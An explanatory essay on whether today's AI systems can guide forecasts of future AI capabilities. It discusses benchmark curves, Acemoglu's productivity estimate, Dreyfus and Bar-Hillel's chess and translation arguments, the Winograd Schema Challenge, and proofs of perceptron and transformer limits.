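# How far today's AI systems can tell us what AI could do decades from now

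## What can and cannot be inferred from today's systems

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from the systems available at the time. A forecaster notes what those systems do well and badly, then extrapolates. This often works over a year or two, but it is open to doubt over several decades because AI systems have changed greatly in much less time than that. This section concerns capabilities, meaning things a system can do to a stated standard, whether or not anyone uses it for those purposes.

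In 2016 Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, published a table in the *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could and could not do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, reprinted the table and noted that it omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. By 2025 most people had these abilities in mind when they spoke of AI.

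Ng's table described its own year fairly and left out nothing obvious. A Royal Society report on machine learning describes similar everyday uses: image recognition, voice recognition and the recommendations of online shops. *Survey of major AI application areas*, an introductory lesson from Ng's own teaching company, lists four main uses of AI on text (sorting documents, searching them, picking out names, and translation), but not free writing. The table misleads only readers who take it as a guide to 2025. Ng looked a little further ahead in a 2017 talk, *The State of Artificial Intelligence*, where he offered a rule of thumb: if a typical person can do something with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it "now, or soon". The rule set no limit on slower tasks, though a listener could easily have assumed that it did.

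### How a language model gets its abilities

Most of the abilities missing from the table arrived with language models. A language model is a neural network, a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers split a huge collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats this process across the whole collection. Developers don't specifically train the network to learn arithmetic or French, but a network that predicts the next line of a proof or computer program well must have learned some of the regularities of proofs and programs.

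Developers then train language models further. They use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for r1, a model it released in January 2025. DeepSeek gave an existing language model hard problems and trained it to do more of what it had just done when its answer was right, and less of it when the answer was wrong.

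A list of abilities becomes outdated under such a process, because the first stage can produce abilities that no one had listed. Specialists have also failed to foresee such abilities. Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems, writes that in about 2021 he thought it obvious that training a model to predict the next token could not yield coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. He now considers that a plain mistake.

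### The argument, and what does not follow from it

The argument against judging distant AI by present AI is that capabilities change quickly compared with the forecast period, and that these changes include new abilities as well as improvements in old ones. Carlini counts five years between models that could barely write a coherent paragraph and models that solve mathematics problems at the level of a beginning PhD student. A forecast made in 2026 for 2050 spans almost five such periods. Writing programs, for example, is a new ability rather than an improvement in tagging photographs. So the failure of every present system at some task does not show that systems in 2050 will fail at it too. The prediction that AI will get much better at what it already does but gain no new abilities is a strong one, and the past decade does not support it.

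The argument gives no dates and no reason to think that any particular ability will arrive. Carlini recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, predicted in the 1970s that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, but no such machine appeared.

Carlini thinks language models could either keep improving or plateau. He points out that physics explains why a taller tower or a hot-air balloon will never reach the moon, but nobody has a comparable law for language models. People have only named things the models would supposedly never do, and models have since done several of them. Yet he also thinks that anyone who promises a machine that can do everything has the burden of proof, and he suspects that some obstacle will turn up, though he admits he has no evidence of what it will be. His example of a plateau is the American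 space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew about tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four, and twelve people walked on the moon between 1969 and 1972. A forecaster in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a lunar base, but the budget share soon halved, and when Carlini wrote, no one had gone back. The analogy concerns money more than technical limits, so it is more useful as a warning about predicting dates than about what is possible.

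Fast progress also doesn't tell us how much further AI has to go. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, a newsletter essay from late 2024, compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which is moving fast but may still be far from the other shore. The essay's best evidence is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, whose long chains of reasoning came from a new training method, not from making earlier models larger. The appearance of this new ability fits the argument above, but it also shows why that argument can't give a timetable. The trend in model size gave no indication of when someone would find the method, and if more such methods are needed, we don't know when they will be found either.

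### What a benchmark score can show

Researchers measure most of this progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so close to the maximum that researchers can no longer use it to distinguish between them. Some saturation is unavoidable because the tasks stay the same while the systems improve, and no system can score above 100%. In practice the maximum is often slightly lower because the answer key is wrong for some questions.

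Between floor and ceiling the score follows a curve, and the curve explains a good deal about failed forecasts. Suppose that a system's ability is a number *a*, that every task in the benchmark has difficulty *d*, and that the chance of solving a task is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

This is the logistic function, a standard tool in the theory of testing. If ability starts four units below the difficulty and rises by one unit a year, the first score is 1.8% and the next year's is 4.7%. A straight line through those two points would take about 31 more years to reach 95%, but the curve takes only six. Near the top the curve flattens, so another year of equal improvement lifts the score only from 95% to 98%, which an observer could mistake for a slowdown in AI.

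The example assumes steady improvement, which a forecaster would need to establish. Even so, it shows how little a forecaster can infer from a score near zero. A system five units below the difficulty scores 0.7% on average, and a system ten units below scores 0.005%. On a test of a hundred questions, both would probably score zero, although one is twice as far away.

Second Thoughts points out that developers test models on the bar exam and not on the practice of law, because an exam needs little outside context and has clear right answers. Tasks of that kind are also the easiest to train on. Benchmarks leave out work such as managing a room of eight-year-olds or sorting out a failing team. One reader of the essay objected that several of its examples are matters of access, since a model cannot advise on a team whose messages it is not allowed to see. That is fair for some of them, but benchmarks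 still favor tasks that are easy to score, and rapidly rising scores are evidence about those tasks.

### Level, profile and mechanism

A present system might be a guide to three things about later ones: how well they perform (their level), which tasks are easy or hard for them (their profile), and how developers build them and how they fail (their mechanism). A system can be a fair guide to one of these and a poor guide to another, though people tend to confuse them. The level goes out of date fastest, as Carlini's five years suggest. Two older forecasts show how a system can be a better guide to the profile than to the mechanism, or the reverse.

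Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. They applied a statistical classifier to data on what each job demands, such as finger dexterity or persuasion, and concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk. Erdil points to a passage where they tie what computers can do to whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency. That explanation of how computers gain abilities was soon obsolete, because no one writes such rules for a neural network.

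The passage does not represent the whole study, however. Naked Capitalism's *Technology Displacing Jobs* places Frey and Osborne among those who expected automation to spread beyond routine, rule-based work. In their presentation slides, they named the bottlenecks they expected: social intelligence, creativity, and perception and manipulation. Image generators and chatbots have since made progress on the first two, so their forecast of which tasks would resist automation was at least partly wrong. One part of the forecast held up, although the original reasoning behind it did not. Frey and Osborne thought that computers would do relatively well wherever success is easy to measure. Erdil agrees that this matters, but for a different reason, which is that reinforcement learning needs measurable results.

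*Prediction Machines*, a 2018 book by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Erdil traces this idea to the systems of 2012 to 2019, when supervised learning dominated and developers trained networks on examples already labelled with the right answer. He thinks generative AI overturned it. The title still describes the mechanism better than he allows, because a language model learns by predicting tokens. The mistake was to assume that a machine trained to predict would be good only for what people ordinarily call prediction. It would be a similar mistake to assume that a chess model can play no better than the games it learned from. Carlini notes that models trained on the games of weaker players went on to play at a higher standard than any game in their training data.

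### Extrapolation and first-principles estimates

Erdil distinguishes two ways to forecast AI, extrapolation and first-principles estimation. Extrapolation projects the past trend in capabilities forward. The economist Robin Hanson used a version of it in 2012, when he asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability the field had covered in twenty years. At that pace, reaching it would take a century or longer. A first-principles estimate starts from the task and considers how much computing power and training data it requires, and how hard it is to tell a good performance from a bad one. It also uses the human brain as proof that the task can be done.

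Erdil grants that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks that AI already performs with some minimal competence. He objects to using it for tasks that present systems cannot do at all, or do very badly. The logistic curve suggests why the two cases differ, since each year's improvement shows up in the score in the middle of the curve but not near zero. Erdil also assumes that most of the future economic gains from AI will come from tasks it cannot yet perform. If he is right, we should expect pure extrapolation to give estimates that are far too low.

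Erdil's evidence is only suggestive, because he chose examples in which extrapolation failed and did not count how often each method had succeeded. First-principles estimates can also be very loose. His own calculation from the human brain leaves the computation needed to find the right algorithm uncertain by at least fifteen orders of magnitude. The method can still produce testable predictions that contradict what today's systems suggest. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated work tasks by how far language models could speed them up, and found that a need for scientific skills made a task less open to automation. Erdil expects the opposite in the longer run. Evolution has had very little time to make humans efficient at science compared with seeing and moving, so he thinks AI has less of a human advantage to overcome there.

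### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

The best-known target of Erdil's critique is an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates how much AI will add to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a technology that makes some tasks cheaper raises productivity across the economy by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving. Erdil's essay and *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which reuses the formula, give the inputs to the formula.

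| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks open to automation by language models, as a share of wages | 19.9% | Ratings by Eloundou and colleagues |
| Portion of those tasks worth automating | 23% | A cost study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues |
| Saving in labour cost on each task | 27% | Early studies of call-centre workers and of writing tasks |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | Labour share of costs in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Erdil rounds it to half) |

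The first two figures multiply to 4.6% of tasks, and the last two to a saving of 15.4% on each. Multiplying these results gives a gain of 0.71% over the whole ten years, or about 0.07% a year. The 0.71% figure matches the April 2024 draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) discusses.

The first row assumes that AI's abilities stay fixed. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks against the language models they knew, and Acemoglu uses their figure for the whole decade, which keeps AI's abilities as they were in 2023. Erdil calls the result a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better", but denies that this is what the decade will bring. The second row assumes that the cost of automation stays where it was at the time of the study. This assumption matters just as much to the result, because the estimate would be about 3% without it.

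Acemoglu argues in the draft that the early studies looked at easy tasks, where success is clear and a system can learn from it. Many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of a good result, so he expects smaller savings there and lowers the estimate to under 0.55%. He kept to that figure in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He said automation pays only where machines are much cheaper or better than people, and the cost of fitting them into a business can cancel the gain. He also conceded a point Erdil insists on, that really large gains would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which could do most of what people can), but he doubts that it is near. He and Erdil therefore disagree more about which abilities AI will gain within ten years than about the arithmetic.

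Other economists have changed the inputs and got very different results. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* keeps the 19.9%, drops the 23%, and replaces the 27% with a productivity gain of 175%, which it projects from experiments with successive models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. The formula then gives about 20%, or 28 times Acemoglu's figure. Some of the difference looks like an artefact, because work done 2.75 times as fast saves 64% of the labour, not 175%. With 64% in the formula, the estimate falls to roughly 7%. Even this much higher forecast keeps the 2023 list of tasks, as does the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which draws on the same ratings.

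*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by the amount of computation they require. As technology advances, machines can perform tasks that require more computation. If the complexity of human work has a maximum, machines can eventually perform all of it; otherwise, some tasks always remain. The model allows AI's abilities to grow beyond today's, but it assumes that computation is what makes a task hard to automate.

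Acemoglu himself told the *Washington Post*, according to MIT News, that the end of 2025 and the beginning of 2026 brought "an acceleration", with AI agents much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. His estimate covers ten years, and he gives reasons for using a fixed list of tasks over that period, though the simplification is debatable. His paper does not provide the further argument needed to apply the same 19.9% to the 2050s.

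## Chess and translation: two limits declared in the 1960s

Acemoglu's estimate keeps one list of tasks fixed for ten years. In the 1960s the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a stronger claim, that digital computers would never be able to do certain tasks, or at least not in the foreseeable future. Dreyfus made this claim about chess, among other things, and Bar-Hillel about translation. Both knew the programs of their day and described their faults accurately. But chess programs now beat every human player, and machine translation is in everyday use. This section looks for the step where their reasoning from those faults to a forecast went wrong.

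### Ten years to the championship

Dreyfus was answering a prediction that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the printed version of the talk, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out. They also predicted that within the same period a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics would value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

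They had some reason for confidence. A program that Newell and Simon had written with J. C. Shaw proved 38 out of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of logic. A program at Los Alamos played poor but legal chess on a reduced board and could beat a beginner. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power still missing. The optimists were judging future AI by the early successes of existing programs, much as their critics would soon judge it by the failures.

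The three men's own chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. At least one colleague had expected something like this. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the colleague's recollection that he had read about the program and laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess".

### Noticing and counting

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired Dreyfus to assess Newell and Simon's work. According to Brey (2001), the invitation came through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) concluded that the research had stalled and that cleverer programs of the same kind would not solve the underlying problem.

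In chess, the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves a player looks ahead. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so three moves by each side can be played in about 35⁶, or nearly two billion, ways. A program therefore needs rules of thumb, called heuristics, for choosing which lines to skip. Dreyfus objected that every known heuristic either threw out some good moves or left too many to examine. Newell had once suggested that the machine consider queen sacrifices now and then, at random, but Dreyfus replied that a good player considers them when the position calls for it.

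To show how a player knows when to look, Dreyfus used a transcript Simon had published of someone thinking aloud at a chessboard. The player first notices that an enemy rook has no defender, and only then works through moves and replies. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working-through "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves wrote that people consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move, which is too few for the player to have found the rook by checking every piece in turn.

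Dreyfus thought it made no sense to say that the player did the checking unconsciously. If unconscious counting were fast and accurate, he argued, the player would have no reason to switch to slow, conscious counting as soon as the rook comes into view. And if it were poor, doing the same thing consciously should not help much. He proposed instead that cues from the whole board stay at the edge of attention, where they make some areas look promising or dangerous without the player listing them.

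He also argued that nobody could write these cues down as rules. A program might need, for example, a definition of a piece in danger. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, whether its capture would uncover a check, who is ahead and who is attacking. Some of those conditions depend in turn on which pieces are in danger, so a full definition is circular. A programmer can break the circle with a crude definition, but then the program plays crudely. People avoid this by making the idea only as precise as the move requires.

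Chess has exact rules, and Dreyfus granted that a machine could in principle calculate the whole game. He thought computers could make a little progress in activities like chess, but none in those like ordinary language. A colleague at RAND saw no evidence that existing machines were close to any upper limit, but Dreyfus answered that "the boundary is near".

This was a strong account of how people play chess, and it was evidence against the idea that a chess master is a fast search program. It established less about machines, because the conclusion would follow only if noticing were the sole way to find a good move, and Dreyfus gave no independent reason to think so. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, made this complaint in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure "to imagine how a particular algorithm can be carried out" as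 a reason to believe that no algorithm would work.

### From Mac Hack to Deep Blue

In 1967 Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, beat Dreyfus at chess. The loss did little damage to his case, since he was a weak player and his argument was about the limits of such programs. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus reported that Mac Hack had since lost every tournament game it played for two years. He rated the computer "at best a class C amateur", roughly an ordinary club player, and thought one should expect a digital machine to level off in this way. Simon's ten years had passed by then, and Dreyfus was plainly right about the date.

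David Levy, a Scottish international master, also made a correct prediction with a deadline. In 1968 he bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. That same year Michie wrote, in a passage Dreyfus quotes, that machines could already play at championship level. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of its day, by 3½ to 1½. He had made no claim about the machines of the 1980s, and one of them, Deep Thought, beat him 4–0 in 1989.

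In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter made the bolder guess that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that strong would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about something else. He labelled this speculation, but it expresses the natural thought that if people need broad intelligence to play superb chess, computers will too.

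IBM's Deep Blue proved the guess wrong in May 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ over six games. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, examined about 200 million positions a second. That is about 36 billion in three minutes, compared with the hundred or fewer that Newell, Shaw and Simon attributed to a person.

This was counting out, the activity that Dreyfus thought would drown in exponential growth. The growth is real, but two things made it manageable. A program need not examine every line, because once it has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore all the other replies to that move. This saving, called alpha–beta pruning, never discards a move that would have changed the result. With *b* legal moves in each position and *d* half-moves (moves by one side) of looking ahead, the number of final positions to examine falls

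from b^d to, at best, about 2 × b^(d/2).

With 35 moves per position and a depth of six, that cuts the count from nearly two billion to about 86,000. The work still grows exponentially with depth, but computer speed also grew exponentially over time. Each extra half-move multiplies the work by the square root of 35, or about six, so a machine that doubles in speed every two years can search one half-move deeper roughly every five years. Deep Blue's custom chips added more depth than that rate would give.

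Searching deeper also solved much of the problem of defining danger. If a piece is in danger, some line of play captures it within a few more moves, and even a crude count of the remaining pieces reflects the loss. Deep Blue's designers, with help from grandmasters, put a good deal of chess knowledge into the formula that scored each position, so the machine was not pure brute force. But nobody had to write down how Kasparov notices things. Dreyfus came close to seeing this in 1965, when he observed that programs without human-like rules of thumb had done at least as well as programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two, in chess, checkers and logic. But he thought that chess had too many continuations for either kind to play it well.

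Simon and Newell's forecast was off by thirty years, and Dreyfus had mistaken slow progress for a limit. A later program nonetheless gives Dreyfus some support. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, using a neural network that judges positions and suggests moves. Rose-Hulman (2024), in slides for a university course, argues that the network must have learned to tell essential features of a position from inessential ones, much as Dreyfus described. The likeness is partial, because AlphaZero still examines far more positions than a human expert does. But to the extent that it holds, a digital computer has acquired something like zeroing in without anyone writing rules for it.

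Success at chess was a poor guide to what machines would do next. Simon and Newell had also expected computers to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in "a visible future". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) judged that computing was still some distance from that, 23 years after Deep Blue's match. An observer in 1997 who followed Hofstadter's guess and took world-class chess as a sign of general intelligence would have expected far too much.

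### The box in the pen

Translation also had an early success on 7 January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University showed the press a machine that turned Russian sentences into English. It had 250 words and six rules of grammar. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that it raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future. By 1958 about 150 people in the United States were working on the problem, at a cost of about $1.5 million a year, according to an estimate in Bar-Hillel's (1960) survey of the field.

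The argument people remember from that survey is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In its example, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have no single word for both, so a translator must choose. Any reader chooses the enclosure at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same, except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

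The usual answer at the time was to let the machine read more of the text. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that enough neighbouring words would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for an intelligent reader. Such a reader knows the usual sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, which John's story doesn't mention. Nearby words can even mislead. A program that takes "pen" to mean a writing pen whenever "inkstand" is nearby will translate "the pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "the inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

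Bar-Hillel's colleagues then asked why people could not give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he called the idea "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing each one, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right time.

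Bar-Hillel ruled out only fully automatic translation as good as a qualified person's, and only for "the foreseeable future". He accepted that sentences like his example might be rare in scientific papers, and he recommended that human editors correct machine output. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, writing that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach" that of qualified human translators, even for scientific and technical texts.

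Some of the people who built translation systems agreed with much of this critique, including Anthony Oettinger, who had made the first mechanical dictionary (Oettinger, 1963). By 1966, five government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, according to Dreyfus. That year, the US National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) compared machine translations with human ones. It found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and American funding largely ended.

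The committee reasonably concluded in 1966 that no one could yet foresee useful machine translation, but it did not rule it out. Dreyfus went further. He thought the finding undermined every prediction of machines that understand language, and he wrote that the goal seemed to be receding ever faster. But translation improved once researchers stopped writing the rules by hand and trained programs on large collections of existing translations.

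### A test for the missing knowledge

Useful translation does not by itself answer Bar-Hillel, because a system can translate most sentences well and still mistranslate his. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed around 2010, tested the difficulty more directly. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, some of whom had helped create the challenge, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Each item comes from a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase.

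Because the sentences come in pairs, a program that always picks the nearer noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. The writers also tried to exclude pairs that word association could settle. For example, they would not accept a racing car passing a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow", since "fast" is already associated with racing cars. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the sentences, managed about three pairs an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences. People got 92% right on about half of that set, and between 90% and 96% on most similar collections.

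The only competition, held in 2016, opened with a qualifying round of 60 ambiguous pronouns from real texts, meant to lead to the harder paired sentences. The best of six systems got 58% right, and most of the others did no better than chance. The table gives later results that Kocijan and colleagues report for the 273 sentences.

| Year | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | 57.1% |
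| 2018 | Language models built for the task | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a general language model from OpenAI | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, a Google language model, with further training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, with further training on thousands of similar sentences | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without further training | 88.3% |

The 2016 competition results gave little reason to expect human-level scores three years later. As on the logistic curve, scores near the floor (here 50%) did not show how close success was.

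### How the test fell

The people who set the challenge did not celebrate. Kocijan and colleagues write that it turned out to be easy to score, and easy for humans, but a poor test of common sense. They quote a February 2011 email to Davis in which Hofstadter, by then wary of inferring intelligence from one skill, predicted that clever engineers would find brute-force methods for these sentences without addressing the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, remarked in the same year that a smart graduate student could probably crack the challenge, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

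Some of the success came from flaws in the test. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that word association is enough to answer 37 of the 273 sentences. A program that got those right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, close to the first result in the table. But those flaws cannot account for RoBERTa's 90%, because even if it answered all 37 correctly, it also got about 89% of the others right.

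Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued more broadly that scores had been inflated by lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge that models had picked up from their training data. Scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these things. Models may also have seen the test itself, which had been on the web for years, though in June 2019 a system got 89% on a different set of sentences that the organisers had never released, where people score 96%. Elazar's group also worked mainly with models trained specifically for the task, whereas GPT-3 had no such training.

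One of the three complaints is odd as a defence of Bar-Hillel. He said that no one could give a machine the knowledge that a reader brings to the sentence. If models do well because they absorbed that kind of knowledge from a huge body of text, then they have a rough version of his encyclopedia that no one had to compile. He was right that the passage about John does not contain the answer, but he mistakenly assumed that a person would have to supply it.

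### What a defender can still say

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were right about the programs they knew, and the Winograd results support them. After sixty years of effort, no one had produced a hand-written encyclopedia that worked. Arpit Sharma designed a reasoning program that solved 84% of the sentences when people prepared the input and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software prepared the input. In the 2016 competition, most entrants had given their systems the specific facts that the published examples required, and the systems failed on new examples.

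Dreyfus's claim applies to neural networks, because they run on digital computers and he had said explicitly that no digital computer could handle ordinary language. A defender could argue that he never attacked learning machines. He did write that real progress would need an entirely different sort of computer, with the brain as the only existing model, and neural networks owe something to the brain. Neither Dreyfus nor Bar-Hillel had a proof like the one that Marvin Minsky and Papert published in 1969 about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. Both men inferred what any machine would need from how people do a task. Kocijan and colleagues admit that they made the same mistake when they assumed that a machine could not work out pronouns without common sense because people use common sense to do it.

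The other defence is that passing a test may not show understanding. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) accepts that the challenge "has been defeated" but says that a program can exploit its weaknesses without human-level intelligence, as it can with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In support of this, models that chose the right noun often could not pick the correct explanation for their choice from a list, and translation systems in 2021 still handled such sentences poorly. To translate "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made" into German, a system has to decide which tool "it" refers to, because the German words for the two tools differ in gender, and the systems often got such choices wrong.

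This defence supports a different claim from Bar-Hillel's. He said that a machine would not choose the right meaning, which is a claim about capability, and a machine that chooses correctly for a strange reason has still chosen correctly. Doubts about understanding matter to a forecaster when they give reason to expect failure at some other task. Kocijan and colleagues, for example, expected AI to have more trouble with a pot knocked off a counter than with a discussion of machine consciousness, a pattern that resembles Moravec's paradox (tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines). They also suggested harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Chatbots now do both every day, though people disagree about how reliably.

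## Proofs that a kind of system cannot do something

Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel inferred the limits of machines from how people play chess and read. A mathematical proof is stronger evidence, because its conclusion holds for every system that meets its assumptions, however much money or ingenuity goes into building it. But a proof needs an exact definition of the system, and engineers can build something that doesn't fit that definition. How much we can infer about later designs from a theorem about one design depends on which of its assumptions they share.

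### The perceptron

The best-known example concerns the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. A perceptron decides whether an input fits a pattern by adding up evidence. The simplest one is a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 1 when on and 0 when off. The unit multiplies each input by a weight and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

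yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ.

Training adjusts the weights and the threshold, but no choice of them lets the unit recognise when exactly one of its inputs is on, a task logicians call exclusive-or. The unit would have to meet four requirements at once.

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

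Adding the two middle requirements gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last row.

One more unit solves the problem. Let a hidden unit h answer yes (1) if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are on. The output unit then answers

yes if x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5.

The total is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 when none or both are on. The proof still holds for a single unit, but it doesn't apply to this network, which has two layers.

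Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, proved limits of this kind for a more capable machine. It first runs many small tests on an image, each covering only a few points, and then weighs the results as above. Such a machine can handle exclusive-or if one test covers both inputs, so Minsky and Papert worked out how much of the image the tests have to cover for different patterns. Tests of three points are enough to check that a figure has no dents, because a dented figure contains two points with a gap somewhere on the straight line between them. But to tell whether the number of black points is odd, at least one test must cover the whole image, as the online guide *reading perceptron book* explains.

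A perceptron also cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each test covers only a small circle. The proof again uses four inequalities. Minsky and Papert drew four long figures that differ only at their ends. The first is in two pieces, so the perceptron's total for it must not exceed the threshold for answering yes. Changing either the left end or the right end joins the pieces, so each change alone must raise the total above the threshold. Making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces again, but no test is wide enough to cover both ends. The total therefore rises by both amounts, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes. Larger tests could help, but on an image of 100 by 100 points, each would have to depend on many hundreds of points.

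These theorems are correct, but Minsky and Papert added a mistaken judgement about networks with more layers. They saw no reason why the virtues of the perceptron should carry over to such networks, and their "intuitive judgment" was "that the extension is sterile", though they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls their judgement the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is harsh on a remark they had labelled as intuition, but many readers did not separate it from the theorems. Papert recalled in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that people had read the book as proof that the neural network approach was dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". He admitted some hostility towards a field he thought was wasting money and effort, but pointed out that more than half of the book was about what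 perceptrons can do.

In 1969 the difficulty with extra layers was training them. The perceptron's learning rule adjusted only the final weights and left the earlier tests as they were. In the 1980s researchers developed practical ways to train the hidden layers too. Papert describes one small network that learned exclusive-or in 2,232 training cycles, each presenting one of the four possible inputs. He wondered whether to be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. He could not have predicted from the theorem or the 2,232 cycles what networks with billions of weights would do.

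Minsky and Papert deliberately studied machines without loops or feedback, which do all their tests in parallel. They also showed that a small program working one step at a time can decide whether a figure is in one piece while remembering only two positions in the image. The difference between parallel and step-by-step work also turned out to matter for language models.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

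Current language models use the transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It passes text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the network's record of every token at once, using information from the other tokens, and the last layer produces probabilities for the next token. A longer text requires more computation in each layer, but no more layers.

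Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that this restricts what a transformer can compute before it produces a token. They showed that a circuit of threshold gates can imitate this computation. A threshold gate, which is a perceptron unit with equal weights, counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed number. The circuit may grow wider as the input gets longer, but its depth (the longest chain of gates in which each needs the output of the one before) stays the same. Complexity theorists call the class of problems such circuits can solve TC⁰.

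Problems that seem to lie outside TC⁰ need a chain of steps that grows with the input. Suppose a model has to work out the final order of five cups from a list of swaps. The obvious method is to follow the swaps one by one, and complexity theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can find the final order for lists of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal say that a transformer also cannot exactly solve systems of linear equations or certain planning problems in one pass. They show that what a transformer computes in one pass is no harder than deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, which is closely related to Minsky and Papert's problem of deciding whether a figure is in one piece.

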